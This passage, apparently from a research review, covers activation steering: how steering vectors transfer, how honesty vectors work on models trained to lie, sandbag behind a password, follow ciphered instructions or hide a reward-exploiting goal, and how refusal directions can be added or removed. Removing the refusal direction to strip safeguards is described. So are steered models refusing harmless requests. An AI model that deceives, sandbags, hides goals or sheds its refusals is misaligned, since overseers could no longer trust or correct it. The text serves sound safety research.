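Many preferences came through more weakly in the new tasks, especially in summaries, and a few came through more strongly. Vectors for headings and for second-person narration transferred poorly in both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while the vector for the style of a tweet worked better than before. Subbiah and colleagues used different judging models and scales for the two settings, so some of the loss may come from the scoring. The result is also little direct evidence about values, since a model can be honest in any style, but it shows that a vector can depend on the task that produced it, even for a target as simple as a heading.

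### New answer format

Tan and colleagues found a bias suggesting that some vectors depend on the form of a multiple-choice question. The matching answer in their data was equally often A or B, and in yes-or-no datasets it was equally often "Yes" or "No", so the vectors should not favour a letter or a word. But in many datasets, steering moved the model much further when the matching answer had one particular letter or word. Vectors generally worked better when the matching answer was "Yes". The favoured letter varied between datasets. B was easier to steer toward on questions about accepting a neutral goal, and A was easier on a set about self-awareness.

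Tan and colleagues call this *steerability bias*. It changes the slope of the line, whereas a model's ordinary tendency to pick A raises the logit of A equally at every coefficient and so only shifts the line up or down. Balancing the data cannot remove steerability bias, because the data were already balanced. In some datasets, the letter and the word explain most of the differences in steerability between inputs, but in others most of the differences remain unexplained.

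Removing the answer options can make the effect vanish, as it nearly did for the refusal vector in Llama 2 7B Chat. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* gives an example for corrigibility. The researchers told a steered model that they would like it to speak more formally and asked whether it authorised the change. Given two options, it chose "Yes, I authorize this change". Asked the same question without options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This is a single example, but it closely fits the definition of a shallow effect because only the format changed.

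Hao and colleagues built some vectors from a single pair of descriptions each, such as an instruction to maximise control over decisions and an instruction to defer to humans. These vectors did not carry over well to multiple-choice questions, though they did somewhat better in the 70B model than in the 8B model.

### Longer answers

None of these retests varies only the length of the answer, so the evidence on longer answers is indirect. Hao and colleagues varied the length of the question.

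Tan and colleagues defend multiple-choice tests partly by arguing that a model that begins its reply with A or B usually goes on to write something consistent with that option. In effect, the first token determines the answer. Free text usually has no such token, and a model could start with an honest sentence and add a false one later.

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* gets closer to free text by scoring whole written answers. GPT-4 answered 50 open-ended questions, with some answers showing the target behaviour and others opposing it, and the researchers measured how likely Llama 2 7B Chat was to produce each answer with and without steering. They focused mainly on the answers for which the unsteered model's preference for the target behaviour was weakest, because these left the most room for improvement.

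Vectors related to honesty did best. Inference-time intervention made true answers more likely and false ones less likely, by 0.08 each on the researchers' rescaled log-likelihood measure. Subtracting the hallucination vector mainly made false answers less likely. The corrigibility vector had erratic effects, and the vector for preferring rewards now made both kinds of answer less likely. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect on the likelihood of true answers relative to false ones. The researchers acknowledge that Llama might assign a low likelihood to GPT-4's phrasing regardless of the content.

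Judging steering by a single generated answer can also miss an effect. In one test, a prompt described the speaker as farsighted, offered a car now or a better one next year, and ended just before the choice. The model still chose to wait when steered with a vector for preferring immediate rewards. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words. The vector raised its probability to 0.39, level with "latter", so a second run could easily have gone the other way.

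All of these prompts are single requests, so they can't show whether steering still works after a long conversation.

### Different system prompts

Changes to the system prompt weakened steering less than changes to the answer format. Tan and colleagues built steering vectors with a standard system prompt ("You are a helpful, honest and concise assistant"), then tested them with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, for example, to always respond truthfully or always untruthfully. In other tests, the system prompt and the user message gave opposite instructions.

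Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting were usually easy to steer in the new ones. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means two rankings agree exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Steering was weaker on average in the new settings, particularly in Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, though this relationship was weak. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model toward things it does not normally do.

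A vector can have a consistent effect on forced choices across characters but a different effect in free text. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector for which of two tasks a model prefers, built while the model acted as its usual assistant. The researchers tested it while the model played six different characters. On average, switching from steering against a task to steering toward it raised the probability of choosing that task from about 0.05 to about 0.95. On open-ended prompts, the same vector appeared to make an evil character more evil and a contrarian more contrarian. Value vectors carry the same risk as this preference vector. If a vector strengthens whatever the system prompt has set up, testing it on a well-behaved assistant will not show what it does to a badly behaved one.

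Part of steering's loss of effect under an opposing system prompt may come from adding the same vector to every input. When the system prompt opposed the target behaviour, a more flexible method in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) beat plain vector addition by 9 to 11 percentage points on corrigibility, hallucination and preference for immediate rewards.

### Which vectors are reliable

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will steer. One is directional agreement, meaning how closely the contrast pairs agree in direction. To measure it, they take the difference between the two activations in each pair and calculate its cosine similarity to the steering vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose one honesty pair gives the difference (3, 4) and another gives (3, −4).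 The steering vector is their average, (3, 0), which has a similarity of only 0.6 to each. Adding it makes only the change that the pairs have in common.

The other property is separability, meaning how far apart the positive and negative examples are compared with the spread within each group. Braun and colleagues measure it by projecting the activations onto the line between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 5 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 5, they overlap heavily, and many dishonest answers fall among the honest ones. Datasets with high agreement and high separability had larger steering effects and fewer inputs steered the wrong way. The two properties are correlated, so they may reflect the same thing.

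Both are useful because a researcher can calculate them before steering a model. But Braun and colleagues tested them only with multiple-choice questions on one model, so a high score doesn't show that a vector will work in free text.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis that extends this work, attributes low agreement to the use of a fixed vector, which it describes as too simple to approximate a behaviour that the model represents non-linearly. Another possible explanation is that the dataset mixes several behaviours under one name. For example, some "honesty" questions might be about admitting ignorance and others about resisting flattery, and the model may handle these separately. The correlations fit both explanations.

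### Better data and a better layer

The retests give little support to the claim that many of these failures come from steering at the wrong layer. Tan and colleagues suspected that the least steerable behaviours might need a different layer, so they repeated the search on those datasets, but the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Subbiah and colleagues chose a layer and a coefficient for each trait and still saw weaker effects in new tasks, although they tried only two layers in each model. Defenders of steering can also attribute many of the failures to poor contrast data.

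Adding more examples of the same kind does not help much. Hao and colleagues found that steering vectors made from many examples damaged the text less than vectors made from a single pair, but the benefit levelled off at around 80 to 100 examples. Braun and colleagues found that different random samples of 200 to 500 examples gave nearly identical vectors, so sampling noise cannot explain why some of those vectors fail.

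Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of presenting the same questions, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they steered about equally well on average. This makes it hard to call any one of them the single direction for the behaviour.

The retests have not ruled out that better questions would help. Tan and colleagues found that the behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, even though the models differ in size, design and training data. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, and listed small or low-quality datasets among the possible reasons for failure. If poor datasets are the cause, rewriting the questions might fix some vectors. But the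 models may also have learned similar representations that a single vector cannot capture.

The evidence that better steering methods help is clearer than the evidence that better layer choices do. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) varies the steering strength from one activation to the next, which made models show the target traits more strongly than constant steering did. Its best versions, which steer at every layer, beat prompting on all three models in that comparison. Yang and colleagues included this method in their comparison of 23 methods and also found that trained methods tend to do better than simple averages. But they counted unwanted changes too, and no steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a good prompt without also causing more unwanted changes.

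## Honesty steering in models that lie

Early tests of honesty vectors mostly checked whether a model gave true answers to questions about popular misconceptions, where a false answer may be a learned mistake rather than a lie. Later experiments used models that can produce the right answer but give a different one. Some were released models put under pressure to mislead. Researchers had trained others to hide something, and developers had trained others to censor political facts. The results conflict. In some experiments an honesty vector helped less than a simple prompt, and in others it removed more than half of the lies a model told under pressure.

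### Telling a lie from a mistake

Several of these studies use MASK, the benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Ren and colleagues built each of its 1,500 examples around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A model that claims in a press statement that the rate was below 5% is lying if it says "above 5%" when asked neutrally, and mistaken if it says "below 5%" there too.

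A language model reads each answer and records which version of the proposition it supports, and a program then compares the records. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them, so small differences between methods should be treated with caution. They also avoided pressure prompts that cite "new evidence", because these might change what the model believes instead of pressuring it to lie.

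*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. Some prompts give the model a reason to misreport a well-known fact. Others put a fact in the system prompt and encourage the model to tell the user something else. These need no separate test of belief because the fact is in the model's context. The rest are requests to stand by a falsehood the model has already stated, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

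The benchmark seems to measure something other than knowledge. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on the neutral questions rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Among ten well-known models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on the fewest examples (26.6%) and Grok 2 on the most (63.0%).

The MASK honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief do not lower it. A steering vector that only made a model vaguer would therefore raise the score, as it would TruthfulQA's truthfulness score. Results that are neither lies nor honest statements can be common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46%, so at least 27% of Claude's results were of this kind.

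Ren and colleagues tested two simple interventions on MASK and concluded that representation engineering can partly improve honesty but leaves room for improvement.

### Five settings with dishonest Claude models

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on Anthropic's own models. They count any statement that the model believes to be false as a lie, even if the user asked for it, whereas Ren and colleagues also require an intention to make someone believe the falsehood. If a user tells a model to answer incorrectly and it names Toronto as the capital of France, it has lied by Wang and colleagues' definition, although it has deceived nobody. This definition suits their aim of catching false statements that the model itself could expose, but it also counts statements the model believes to be false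 as lies when it makes them while playing a role.

They used five settings, each with its own evidence that the model knows better.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7 misstates a fact when a role gives it a reason to | It states the fact correctly without the pressure |
| Harm Pressure | Sonnet 3.7 picks a wrong multiple-choice answer when the user hints at a harmful purpose | It picks the right one when the question is neutral |
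| Password Lock | A fine-tuned Sonnet 3.7 gets maths problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | A fine-tuned Sonnet 3.7 obeys instructions written in a simple cipher and denies knowing of any | It obeys new instructions in the same cipher |
| Auditing game | A fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 exploits biases in the system that scores its answers and hides this goal | It sometimes gives the goal away when made to speak as another character |

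No technique could use examples or answers from the settings themselves. This rule imitates the situation where honesty matters most, when a model knows something its overseers cannot check. It also strengthens the claim that the false statements are lies, since training on unrelated data cannot teach a model facts it doesn't know.

The evidence is weakest for Password Lock, because the model fails by default and succeeds only when given the password. Wang and colleagues showed the model its own solutions, without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements. The AUROC, the chance that a false item gets a higher suspicion score than a true one, was 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing. The model could therefore usually recognise its wrong solutions.

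The researchers built the honesty vector from a single contrast pair. Both prompts had a harmful system prompt and a question about whether the assistant had harmful goals, followed by either a confession or a denial. They took the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token in a middle layer and tried a few coefficients between 1 and 2. Simpler pairs they had tried worked less well.

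Fine-tuning did better, raising the average honesty rate over the five settings from 27% to 52%. The researchers had Claude write about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception, and trained the model to reply to them honestly. In one example, a car-repair assistant admits that its instructions tell it to play down safety faults. Adding a prompt that announces a mode in which the model writes only completely honest text raised the rate to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated material such as code and web text had clearly less effect, so the models were not simply forgetting their training to lie.

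Steering raised the honesty rate, but less than simple prompting and fine-tuning did. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on honest answers while steering it toward dishonesty, hoping it would overcompensate once the steering stopped. That did not beat prompting either.

The single-pair vector made the models worse at a second task, recognising false statements. When judging transcripts from the five settings, the unsteered models averaged an AUROC of 0.82, while those steered toward honesty averaged 0.54, close to guessing. The vector may have damaged the models' judgement at that strength. But a model that has become more honest should be at least as good at saying whether a statement is false, so the result is hard to reconcile with the vector making them more honest in general.

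The researchers also added random noise to the activations, because disrupting a model might make it worse at keeping a secret. Noise generally did not help, except in Password Lock, where it worked extremely well, so a gain in that setting is poor evidence that an honesty vector works. With less effort than any of these methods require, an auditor can instead give the model an honesty prompt and sample several answers. In every setting except the one with the cipher, four such answers included an honest one more often than a single answer from the fine-tuned model was honest.

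On Harm Pressure, a vector that improves the score makes the model more honest but less harmless. One question comes from a user who wants to steal a neighbour's WiFi password, and the model counts as honest if it picks the tool that would work. Wang and colleagues forced the model to answer rather than refuse, and they take no position on whether lying is better when refusal is impossible.

Wang and colleagues say that steering might work better with dedicated development, and that honesty may be an unusually difficult concept to steer.

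### Models that censor political facts

Models that researchers train to lie may differ from models that became dishonest in other ways. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, avoided this problem by using Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They tested two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. From 960 candidate questions, they chose 90 on 12 topics that Qwen3 answered least accurately, which favours false answers over refusals. The test also had more than 1,500 facts, which they extracted from an uncensored model's answers and verified with another model.

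Two findings suggest that the models know the truth when they answer falsely about Tiananmen Square. They sometimes give the correct facts when asked the same question again, and they can also tell which of their own answers are false. When Casademunt and colleagues presented an answer as though another model had written it, the larger model classified it correctly 86% of the time and the smaller one 83%, compared with 92% and 96% for an uncensored judge.

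The researchers made two honesty vectors. One came from the contrast pair that Wang and colleagues had used. The other was a difference of means over 306 pairs. In each pair, the model stated the same true sentence, once after an instruction to be factual and once after an instruction to be false. The researchers tried each vector at half and three quarters of the model's depth, at two strengths, on ten development questions. Both vectors raised the honesty score by similar amounts, but only the second made the models lie less, so they used it for the main test.

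In the table, the honesty score is a judge's rating from 0 to 100 of how accurate and complete an answer is. The other columns give the percentage of answers that contradict at least one known fact.

| Method | 32B: honesty score | 32B: answers with a falsehood | 8B: honesty score | 8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6 | 17.2 | 45.4 |
| System prompt asking for accurate facts | 52.3 | 35.2 | 19.8 | 36.2 |
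| Fine-tuning on honesty data | 52.0 | 32.9 | 40.2 | 37.0 |
| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 46.4 |
| 16 truthful answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 48.4 |
| Plain text for the model to continue | 62.9 | 16.9 | 34.8 | 29.4 |

The last method drops the usual chat formatting and has the model continue a document that contrasts a censored AI's answer with one from an "Unbiased AI".

On the larger model, steering beat both the system prompt and fine-tuning, whereas on Claude both had beaten steering. On the smaller model, steering did much worse than fine-tuning. It cut refusals from 17.6% to 9.7% and raised the share of known facts in an answer from 14.1% to 23.0%, but about as many answers as before contained a falsehood.

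Some of the gains in these experiments may have little to do with honesty. Sixteen truthful answers in the prompt made the models more truthful, but so did sixteen random chats and fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that several techniques work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. They also tested versions of the models that others had edited by deleting a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, then lightly fine-tuning to repair the damage. Over ten answers per question, the larger model normally revealed 68.8% of the facts, compared with 84.9% under honesty steering and 85.7% with the refusal direction deleted. For the smaller model, the figures were 26.5%, 39.5% and 42.5%. The two interventions may work in different ways, but a vector meant to represent honesty should do better on a test of honesty than an edit that only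 targets refusal.

### A vector from fifty scenarios

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, got much larger effects with a vector made from 50 scenarios. In each one, the system prompt gives the model a role and states a failure it was responsible for, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. Each prompt has two versions, which differ only in whether the closing instruction tells the model to report truthfully or to deflect. The vector is made from the answers that the model being steered writes to both versions. A reply that leaves out the failure counts as dishonest, whereas on MASK only explicit falsehoods do.

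Herbster and colleagues averaged the activations over each answer, trained a probe to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, and used the probe's weights as the steering direction. They then steered in three ways. The first adds a constant vector to the activations at every token. The other two change the activations only at tokens that the probe classifies as dishonest. The target method shifts them so that the probe's output is a fixed value on the honest side, and the mirror method reflects them across the probe's boundary.

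The researchers tested the vector on Llama 3.3 70B with 112 new scenarios, using a judge model that scored honesty from 0 to 100. The model scored 93 with an honest system prompt and 24 with a deceptive one. Under the deceptive prompt, steering raised the score to 75 with the constant vector, 77 with the target method and 62 with the mirror method. The researchers chose the layer and strength from a sweep that apparently used these same scenarios, which would inflate the scores slightly. They also ran 20 conversations of five turns, in which a simulated user pressed the model on one concealed part of a failure at a time. All three methods kept honesty close to the level of the honest prompt throughout. The single-question tests of earlier vectors could not show whether the effect lasts through a conversation.

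The more demanding tests used the same vector on problems unlike the 50 scenarios. All the numbers in the table are percentages.

| Test | Unsteered | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score, Llama 3.3 70B | 53.6 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| MASK honesty score, Qwen 3.6 27B | 63.2 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| Among Us games that the honest side won | 49 | 95 | 80 |
| MASK honesty score, misaligned Llama | 46.2 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
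| Misaligned answers, misaligned Llama | 40.7 | 24.2 | 20.8 |

On MASK, the vector helped most with well-known facts and facts given in the prompt, and less with categories further from its training scenarios, such as invented statistics. Herbster and colleagues report a single honesty score, with no separate count of evasive answers. On this benchmark, they compare the steered models only with unsteered ones, so the results don't show whether asking the models to be honest would have worked as well.

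The misaligned model is a copy of Llama that the researchers fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such narrow training can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The fine-tuning lowered the copy's MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the honesty vector, made from the original model, raised it well above its level before fine-tuning. The vector also removed about half of the copy's misaligned answers, so it affected more than honesty but did not act as a general vector for good behaviour.

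Herbster and colleagues show that the honesty direction from the original model still has an effect after the model becomes emergently misaligned. They conclude that emergent misalignment does not rotate the direction, but to show that, they would need to compare it with a vector built from the misaligned model itself.

The last test was AuditBench, a set of models that have a hidden behaviour and have learned not to confess to it. An AI investigator tries to discover the behaviour using several tools, one of which produces answers from the model while it is steered. The investigator found the hidden behaviour in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, 35% to 39% with the honesty vector that came with the benchmark, and 83% to 91% with the new vector. The discovery rate does not directly measure the model's honesty, because a steered model might reveal its behaviour by displaying it more openly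 without admitting to it.

### Why the results conflict

Herbster and colleagues calculate that their target method cut dishonesty on MASK by 60%, compared with 15% for the vector that Wang and colleagues used. They attribute much of the gap to better contrast data and a thorough search for the right layer. Other differences between the studies could also explain it.

The two new selective steering methods explain little of the gain in honesty, because adding a constant vector raised Llama's MASK score to 77.1%, which is between their scores. Using a probe to find the direction also explains little, because on Llama the probe's direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the ordinary difference-of-means direction.

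The contrast data is a plausible cause, since averaging over 50 scenarios removes much of what is peculiar to any one pair. But the number of pairs cannot be all that matters, because when Casademunt and colleagues replaced one pair with 306, the honesty score on their development questions barely changed, although the models told fewer lies. Their 306 pairs are short factual statements, while the 50 scenarios contain whole answers in which the model either admits something or conceals it. The content of the examples may have mattered more than their number.

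AuditBench gives the best evidence for this, because its own honesty vector and the new one steered the same models. The choice of model therefore cannot explain why one vector did slightly worse than no steering and the other roughly doubled the discovery rate. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the data, because Herbster and colleagues also changed the steering method.

The choice of layer could matter a good deal. Herbster and colleagues tried all 80 layers of Llama and found that the vector worked best at layer 26, about a third of the way through. In the newer Qwen 3.6 27B, the best was the middle layer, 32 of 64. Wang and colleagues steered only in the middle, and Casademunt and colleagues tried only half and three quarters of the depth, so both would have found the best layer in Qwen but missed it in Llama. Nobody has published an equivalent sweep for Claude, so whether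 Wang and colleagues picked a bad layer is unknown. Earlier searches on other behaviours rarely turned a weak vector into a strong one, which counts slightly against that possibility.

The models also differ, and Llama 3.3 70B may be easier to steer toward honesty than the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on honest and dishonest instructions and tested it on role-play, where it detected deception in this model with an AUROC of 0.964. Casademunt and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 0.963. Wang and colleagues tried a similar method on Claude Haiku 3.5 and got 0.696, rising to at most 0.816 with other layers and settings. Probes on the two Qwen3 models in the censorship study reached 0.791 and 0.817. A direction that detects deception well will not necessarily steer well, but Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the most successful study, does seem to have an honesty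 direction that carries over unusually well between settings.

The vector also reduced dishonesty in the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. The target method cut the dishonesty rate by about 41% there, compared with 60% on Llama, and the unsteered Qwen model lied less to begin with.

The similarity between the training examples and the tests also explains some of the pattern. MASK often puts the model in a role that rewards deception, as the 50 scenarios do. AuditBench requires a model to admit to something when questioned, and the honest answers in the scenarios are admissions of this kind. The smaller gains on invented statistics fit this explanation. But Wang and colleagues made their vector from data they describe as similar to MASK, and tested it on known facts and facts given in the prompt, the two categories where the other vector did best. If similarity were enough, their vector should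 have done well there.

Differences between the behaviours may better explain why steering did poorly on average across the five settings. Failing at maths without a password, or following orders in a cipher, is quite unlike covering up a mistake. Herbster and colleagues did not test their vector on behaviours like these.

A fair test would apply both vectors to the same model and the same MASK questions, with a full layer search for each, and compare them with an honesty prompt and honesty fine-tuning. Until someone runs it, the conflicting results support only the conclusion that one contrast pair and a single middle layer are a poor test of what steering can do for honesty, and that a better vector can greatly reduce lying in at least two open models. Whether such a vector would beat a good prompt is still unknown.

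### Honest players and bad players

In the party game Among Us, a few secret impostors try to eliminate the other players, called crewmates, and have to lie about who they are during discussions. Herbster and colleagues used a version in which language models play every part, and steered only the two impostors toward honesty. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. According to Herbster and colleagues, the creators of this version had found steering ineffective.

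The win rate shows that the steered impostors played worse, but not why. They might have refused to deny being impostors, lost track of their role and acted like ordinary crewmates, or become weaker players in general. Any of these would help the crewmates win.

Herbster and colleagues dismiss weaker play as an explanation, saying that their two selective methods restore honesty without measurable loss of ability. Their results contradict this for the target method, which lowered Llama's score on a test of general knowledge by about 16 points. The mirror method lowered it by only about 3 points, so its smaller effect on the game is the safer figure. That effect, a rise from 49% to 80%, is still large. Weaker play may explain part of the 95%, but probably not most of the effect.

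It is harder to rule out that the impostors stopped playing their role. Herbster and colleagues found that steering worked much better when they edited the activations of the prompt as well as the reply. With the target method, the honesty score was 77 when they steered all tokens and 42 when they steered only the reply. They suggest that editing the prompt weakens the deceptive instruction before the model starts to write. An impostor's role also comes from its prompt, so the same edit could weaken that role along with any inclination to lie about it. MASK has the same ambiguity, because a model that ignores its role and answers the question will usually look honest.

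Two results suggest that the vector does more than make a model ignore its instructions. In the 50 scenarios, the model followed an instruction in both the honest and the dishonest answers, so obedience should largely cancel out of the vector. The vector also revealed hidden behaviour in AuditBench, where the behaviour comes from the model's training and the prompt gives the model no role to abandon.

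Even if the steered impostors did become honest, it isn't clear that an honesty vector should have this effect. An honest person can still bluff in a card game, because everyone at the table knows the rules. Ren and colleagues left obvious role-play and fiction out of MASK, reasoning that they may not trigger genuine deceit. An impostor's denial is a lie under Wang and colleagues' definition, but they also list refusing harmless fictional role-play as a side effect that would make an honest model less useful. An honesty vector that suppressed deception in games as well as in fraud would make a model worse at fiction, negotiation exercises and acting as an opponent in training.

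Researchers could settle some of this by recording more than who wins the game. They could compare each impostor's statements with the state of the game and count the denials, admissions and silences. They could check whether steered impostors still try to eliminate crewmates, and whether steered crewmates, who have no need to lie, play as well as unsteered ones. They could also use MASK's method and ask each impostor its role privately, outside the discussion. An impostor has become more honest if it names its role in private, keeps hunting crewmates and will not deny the role in public. If it no longer seems to know it is an impostor, its truthful-sounding statements are little evidence of honesty.

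## Steering toward harmlessness and refusal

Most experiments on steering a language model toward harmlessness steer its refusals, partly because refusals are much easier to detect than harm. Researchers have also published long lists of harmful requests. A chat model already refuses most of these and answers almost any ordinary request, so it is easy to set up a contrast between refusing and answering.

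Harmful requests differ from ordinary ones both in content and in how the model is about to respond. The difference between the mean activations for the two sets may therefore represent danger, refusal, or both.

### One direction for refusing

The refusal vector that Panickssery and colleagues made from multiple-choice answers barely changed what a model wrote. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, got much stronger effects by using whole requests. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at each formatting token after the user's request. They kept the vector that controlled refusal best on 32 further requests of each kind while disturbing the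 model least.

In all these models, one direction largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Adding this direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and hardly changed their scores on tests of general knowledge and maths.

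The result suggests that a model's refusals can change while its knowledge of harm does not. Tests of general knowledge and maths can't confirm this, because they don't measure whether the model knows what is harmful. Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect, and acknowledge that they don't know what it represents. They say it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name.

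### Different refusals, similar effects

Models decline requests for many reasons besides danger. A question may be too vague to answer, or may ask for something the model can't do, such as taste food. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, refusals to give professional advice, replies to incomplete questions and mistaken refusals of harmless questions. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

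In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal were clearly distinct. Pairs typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusing vague or impossible requests. If each direction controlled only its own kind of refusal, an operator could make a model stricter about hate speech without affecting anything else.

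Joad and colleagues, however, found that steering made models refuse more without making them better at choosing what to refuse. They tested every direction on the same 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. In Gemma, the hate speech direction raised refusals to 100% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person raised them to 100% and 97%. Across all 11 directions and all three models, the share of prompts that the model handled correctly stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, compared with 50% before steering.

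At these strengths most scores are close to 100%, so the directions have little room to differ. But Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts still rose together. They trace the common effect to a small core of sparse autoencoder features that the directions share.

The directions did change how the model refused. Some made it briefly express confusion, some made it stress that it is not human, and some made it give moral judgements or professional disclaimers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two directions, one from questions that a model refuses because it lacks the knowledge and one from questions it refuses as unsafe. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more acceptable requests. The increase was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen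 and small in Gemma. The reasons the models gave for refusing differed between the two directions.

Researchers haven't settled how many directions are needed to control refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that a vector can cause refusals without giving reliable control over them, and cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found several independent refusal directions. These findings are compatible with the results of Arditi and colleagues, because many different directions can make a model refuse.

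### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal, which the usual contrast mixes. They recorded activations in three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B) at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the model's reply.

Zhao and colleagues' method relies on the cases that a model gets wrong, when it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the end of the request, the activations in these cases grouped by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The method therefore takes a "harmfulness direction" from the end of the request and a "refusal direction" from the point just before the reply. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was only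 about 0.1.

On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. On the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals. Because both directions can cause refusals, whether a vector changed the model's internal representation of the request or only its reply can't be inferred from a refusal rate.

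To tell these apart, Zhao and colleagues placed requests inside a prompt that asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, where the correct answer was "No", adding the harmfulness direction began to change the model's answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

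This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. The refusal direction behaved much like a general push toward saying no, since subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly" even though the requests had become no more dangerous. The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to a question about harm. The test can't show more than that, because the model only had to choose between two words.

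Zhao and colleagues also tested directly whether a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still recognizing them as harmful. They measured how much closer the activation at the end of a request was to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. After fine-tuning on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but this measure hardly changed. The researchers report similar results for the refusal representation, so it isn't clear where in the model the fine-tuning had its effect.

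Other researchers have since found a similar separation in other models. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a harm direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations but has a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal signal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model that represents harm in nearly the same way in English and several Indian languages. The model detects harm in its middle layers, while the change that produces a refusal comes in later layers and is almost at right angles to the harm direction. This would explain how a model can recognise a harmful request in every language but refuse it more often in some languages than in others.

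The separation between recognising danger and refusing matters for repairing models. If a model answers dangerous requests because it no longer recognises them as dangerous, it may need better safety training. If it recognises the danger but answers anyway, the fault lies in how later layers use that information. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that refusal rates cannot distinguish the two faults, and its attempt to do so with a probe failed.

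A system that steers only when a request is harmful needs a way to detect harm, and a harm signal that remains when a model stops refusing could provide one. Zhao and colleagues used theirs to classify requests and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the job. On harmless requests that the three models had wrongly refused, their detector was right 100%, 79% and 92% of the time, compared with 84%, 50% and 50% for Llama Guard. On harmful requests that the models had accepted, it was more accurate than Llama Guard for Llama 2 (94% against 46%) and Llama 3 (59% against 37%), but slightly less accurate for Qwen 2 (55% against 59%).

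### Steering only some requests

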